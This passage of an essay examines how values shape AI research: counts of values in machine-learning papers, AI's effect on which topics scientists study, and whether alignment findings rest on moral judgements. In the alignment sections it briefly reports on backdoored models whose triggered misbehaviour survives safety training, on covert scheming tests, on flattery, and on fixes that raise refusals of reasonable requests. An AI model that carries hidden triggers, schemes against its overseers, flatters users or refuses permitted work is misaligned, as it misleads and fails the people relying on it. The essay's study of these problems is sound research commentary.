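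Efficiency is another example. It could mean that a laboratory with little money can afford to run a program. But only 15 per cent of the papers that praised efficiency valued low resource use, and many presented efficiency as a way to build larger systems. Over the decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

Birhane and colleagues' counts are better evidence than the argument about power. The counts record what authors write, but a program that researchers praised for running on huge datasets may also run on a cheap laptop. They show that authors rarely discuss who benefits, which leaves open who does. Authors also have few pages in which to persuade conference reviewers, so an author who cares about justice may not mention it in a paper about a faster algorithm.

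The annotation itself required judgement. Pairs of researchers annotated 40 of the papers independently and agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether a sentence expressed a value. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each picked 10 per cent of sentences at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, the researchers' agreement about the values in a paper was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed much more closely about which values were most common overall. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) cites an earlier version of the study in which 87 per cent of papers valued performance, so small differences between the figures probably don't mean much.

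Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers and don't claim that the percentages hold for the whole field. NeurIPS introduced ethical guidelines for reviewers in 2021 and a code of ethics in 2023, so a sample of more recent papers might well contain more discussion of harm.

A newer study covers many more papers than the older one, but only their abstracts. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, used them to build word-based programs that detect each value, and ran the programs on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Papers in AI fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty, as in the older study. Papers on operating systems and computer architecture emphasised efficiency and performance,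 while those on human–computer interaction were more likely than papers in traditional fields to mention openness. In the AI fields, mentions of seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

A program can process far more abstracts than six people can, but it can find only the ten values on its list. Birhane and colleagues tested automatic methods and found that these methods missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot. A term like "state-of-the-art" is easy to find, but a concern for the people in a dataset may take a paragraph to express. The two studies agree on which values AI researchers advertise, but neither covers the period when language models became research tools.

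### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The values that a field rewards can also affect which questions people ask. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such an effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

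A language model identified which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. It found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total, and its labels matched those of experts fairly well. Another program then turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. The distance between two papers shows how different their subjects are.

To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, Hao and colleagues found its centre and then the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

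knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Here pᵢ is the position of one paper, and c is the average position of all n papers. For example, four papers at 0, 2, 4 and 10 on a line have a centre of 4 and an extent of 6. If the last paper moves from 10 to 6, the centre moves to 3 and the extent falls to 3.

Samples of AI papers had a median extent 4.63 per cent smaller than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus sub-fields. One unusual paper can greatly affect this measure, as the example shows, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics.

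Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others. Scientists who want to advance their careers therefore have a reason to choose questions that AI can help with, even if science as a whole would gain more from work on neglected ones.

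According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume" of topics by 4.63 per cent. This figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole by that amount. Fewer than 1 per cent of papers in the sample used AI, so those papers could cover a narrow range of topics while the rest of science stayed as broad as before. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write papers that use AI.

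It is also uncertain whether using AI causes scientists to publish more and be cited more. Successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI because they have more money and better students. The gap between scientists who use AI and those who don't remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause. They also considered why AI papers might cluster. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to where scientists used AI, but the amount of available data seemed to matter. Shared terms such as "neural network" might also make the AI papers' coordinates more alike than their subjects are.

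If data are the main reason, older decisions about what to measure influence what scientists study now. Suppose a regulator recorded pesticides in rivers for thirty years and never recorded solvents. A toxicologist with an AI tool can publish several papers on pesticides before a colleague has collected enough samples to start studying solvents. Neither the toxicologist nor the tool's developer has judged that pesticides matter more.

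An AI tool that supplies missing data can shift researchers' attention towards less-studied subjects. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have found no sign yet of a similar shift in early-stage drug development.

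The two studies are compatible because one averages over many tools and the other examines a single tool that filled a gap in the data. We can't infer from either how broad science ought to be. Hao and colleagues note that when many scientists work on the same problem, they can check one another's results and reach practical solutions sooner. People with a disease that thousands of laboratories study may welcome this concentration, but those with rare diseases have reason to object.

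### Are claims about alignment partly moral?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Their values are more visible than those of researchers in most fields, since their purpose is to prevent harm. But much of their work consists of experiments with numerical results, which they often present as ordinary technical findings.

Dung argues that this research is more value-laden than most science, for two reasons. Its errors could do great harm, because companies and regulators may rely on its results when deciding which systems to release. Its central claims also mix facts with value judgements, because people have to judge which behaviour is desirable before they can say whether a system is aligned.

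A common way to train a language model to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" is to reward answers that people rate highly. If the share of answers that users rate as helpful rises from 60 to 90 per cent, training has made the model more helpful by that standard. Dung points out that a long and careful answer may help people more than their ratings suggest, because it takes effort to read. A teacher who counts an answer as helpful only if the user learns something might find that the share of helpful answers fell from 60 to 55 per cent. The teacher and the developer could agree about every answer the model gave and every test the users took, and still disagree about whether the training worked.

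Researchers can reply that the value judgement only determines what they study. Ethical alignment is the problem of choosing the right goals, and technical alignment is the problem of making a system pursue whatever goals its designers have chosen. A technical researcher can take a definition of "helpful" as given and find out how well a method meets it, much as Betz's toxicologist states a finding for each way of counting tumours. The philosopher Uwe Peters makes a similar argument against treating mixed claims as a special problem for science.

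Dung accepts for the sake of argument that researchers could work this way, but says that they mostly don't. In the experimental alignment studies he discusses, no abstract describes an assumption as ethical or says that the results depend on one. In an influential study of training with human ratings, Bai and colleagues let the people they paid to rate answers decide what counted as "helpful" and "harmless". They said this was enough for exploring technical alignment, and that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help settle how AI should behave. But they didn't state their main results as conditional on the raters' judgements.

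This answer concerns only how researchers write, so the reply still stands in principle. Bai and colleagues could have met much of the objection by writing "more helpful, according to our raters". Dung's evidence also comes from only a small set of studies, and he says it would take a full literature review to confirm how common the practice is.

Value judgements matter more in some experiments than in others. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove this behaviour. Someone had to decide that the behaviour was bad, but whether the trigger still works after training is a factual question, and people with very different values can accept the answer. Whether a chatbot has become harmless, however, depends on whose idea of harm one uses.

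### Which alignment research can a machine check?

AI companies now want AI agents to do much of this research. How far people can trust the results depends on the task. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some tasks, the goal is to raise a number, such as a test score. Others are ordinary empirical science, in which researchers run experiments and debate what the results mean. Conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might deceive its overseers, often has neither a score nor a decisive experiment, so people have to assess the arguments themselves.

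Alignment researchers try to raise a number called the performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. They wanted to know whether people could train systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak language model to train a stronger one. Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model reaches 90 per cent when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 81 per cent when trained on the weak model's partly wrong answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 per cent of the gap. An agent can try hundreds of training methods and keep the one that scores highest. It would take empirical research, and probably conceptual research too, to find out whether that method would still work when the weak supervisor is a person and the strong system is far more capable than any person.

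In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't state a rule for it. "Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" are those on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

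A task can be fuzzy without being value-laden. Most of the difficulties that worry Bowkis and colleagues are epistemic. Developers can't safely release a powerful system to find out whether it is dangerous, so they must rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these about the real system. Whether that judgement is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values.

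Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. An assessment that wrongly treated the tests as independent could therefore understate this chance by as much as a factor of 10,000, even if each test were sound.

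Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Reviewers tend to catch obvious errors, so training removes those and leaves the ones reviewers are likely to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might store a secret test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. Many copies of one model may also share a blind spot.

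Values matter when someone uses the assessment. If the evidence suggests a 2 per cent chance that a new system is scheming, a company has to decide whether that risk is low enough to release it. This is Rudner's problem on a larger scale. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, because someone has to judge which lines of work are worth pursuing.

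Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures. Counting successes requires a list of failures and a rule for when one counts as mitigated. Suppose one listed failure is flattery, and an agent's fix cuts flattering replies from 40 per cent of test conversations to 10 per cent. The agent has succeeded if the rule requires a reduction of at least half, but failed if the rule requires a rate below 5 per cent. If the fix also raises the model's refusals of reasonable requests from 2 per cent to 8 per cent, someone must decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

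Once the failures and the rule have been chosen, whether an agent succeeded is mostly a factual question that an outsider with the model and the tests could check. Ten successes would be good evidence that agents can do useful safety work when people can state a target precisely. They would be much weaker evidence that agents could have found the failures or ranked them by importance. Even the experienced safety researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which projects were worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the targets in the early stages of automation and agents to take over more of this work later.

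Who chooses the list of failures therefore matters as much as who does the work. A company that chooses the failures for its own model may leave out those that would be expensive to fix or embarrassing to admit, and nobody would know from the success rate. An honest company could make a similar list because some failures are easier to measure than others.

### What different remedies would change

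The simplest remedy is to state value assumptions. Dung wants alignment researchers to say in the abstract and the results which assumptions are ethical, and where reasonable people might reject them. For the flattery experiment, one sentence could say that the team accepted some extra refusals in exchange for less flattery. This would not change the result or the model, but readers who dislike refusals would know to check the refusal rate.

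Stating assumptions takes little effort, but authors have to decide which ones are controversial enough to mention, and they may not notice those they share with everyone they know. Dung also observes that stating an unreasonable assumption openly doesn't improve it.

Publishing results under several measures shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend HELM, a benchmark for language models, as an example. Its developers chose tasks that resemble socially important uses of language models and scored them on several measures, so that other qualities weren't neglected in favour of accuracy. They also acknowledge that the tasks and measures are contested and state what is missing. People with different priorities can agree to use a model that scores best on every measure, and if the ranking changes between measures, they can see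 exactly what they disagree about.

The drawback of using several measures is that they may not produce a winner. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" accepts that a single score can make decisions simpler, and a busy engineer may prefer one. Using several measures also doesn't broaden what a benchmark tests. If the university with the fish benchmark reported accuracy, missed poisons and false alarms for all forty tools, the figures would still cover only fish.

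Only outside scrutiny of goals is likely to change what the benchmark tests. Dung suggests citizens' panels, in which a representative group of people hears from experts and then discusses what the research should assume. He thinks alignment research should be "informed and modestly constrained" by public opinion but need not follow it, since researchers know things the public doesn't and have a right to pursue their own concerns. He also wants more public funding, because a few companies do most of the leading alignment research and profit from the systems they study. Universities and researchers in other countries might start from different assumptions and notice what the companies take for granted.

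Scrutiny is slower and more expensive than the other remedies, and it can also fail. A panel that hears only from a company's experts may approve the company's list, and a public funder may prefer projects that produce results before the next election. As a smaller step, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li propose that conference reviewers ask why a benchmark contains the tasks it does. They admit that reviewers don't yet have enough good examples to know what a satisfactory answer would look like.

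The choice of what a benchmark tests is much easier to change before the benchmark is published. A panel of anglers, factory workers and parents could have asked the university for a cancer test at that stage, when changing the plan would have meant finding another dataset. Five years later, the same request would mean retesting forty tools, and the top-ranked teams would have good reason to defend the existing fish benchmark.
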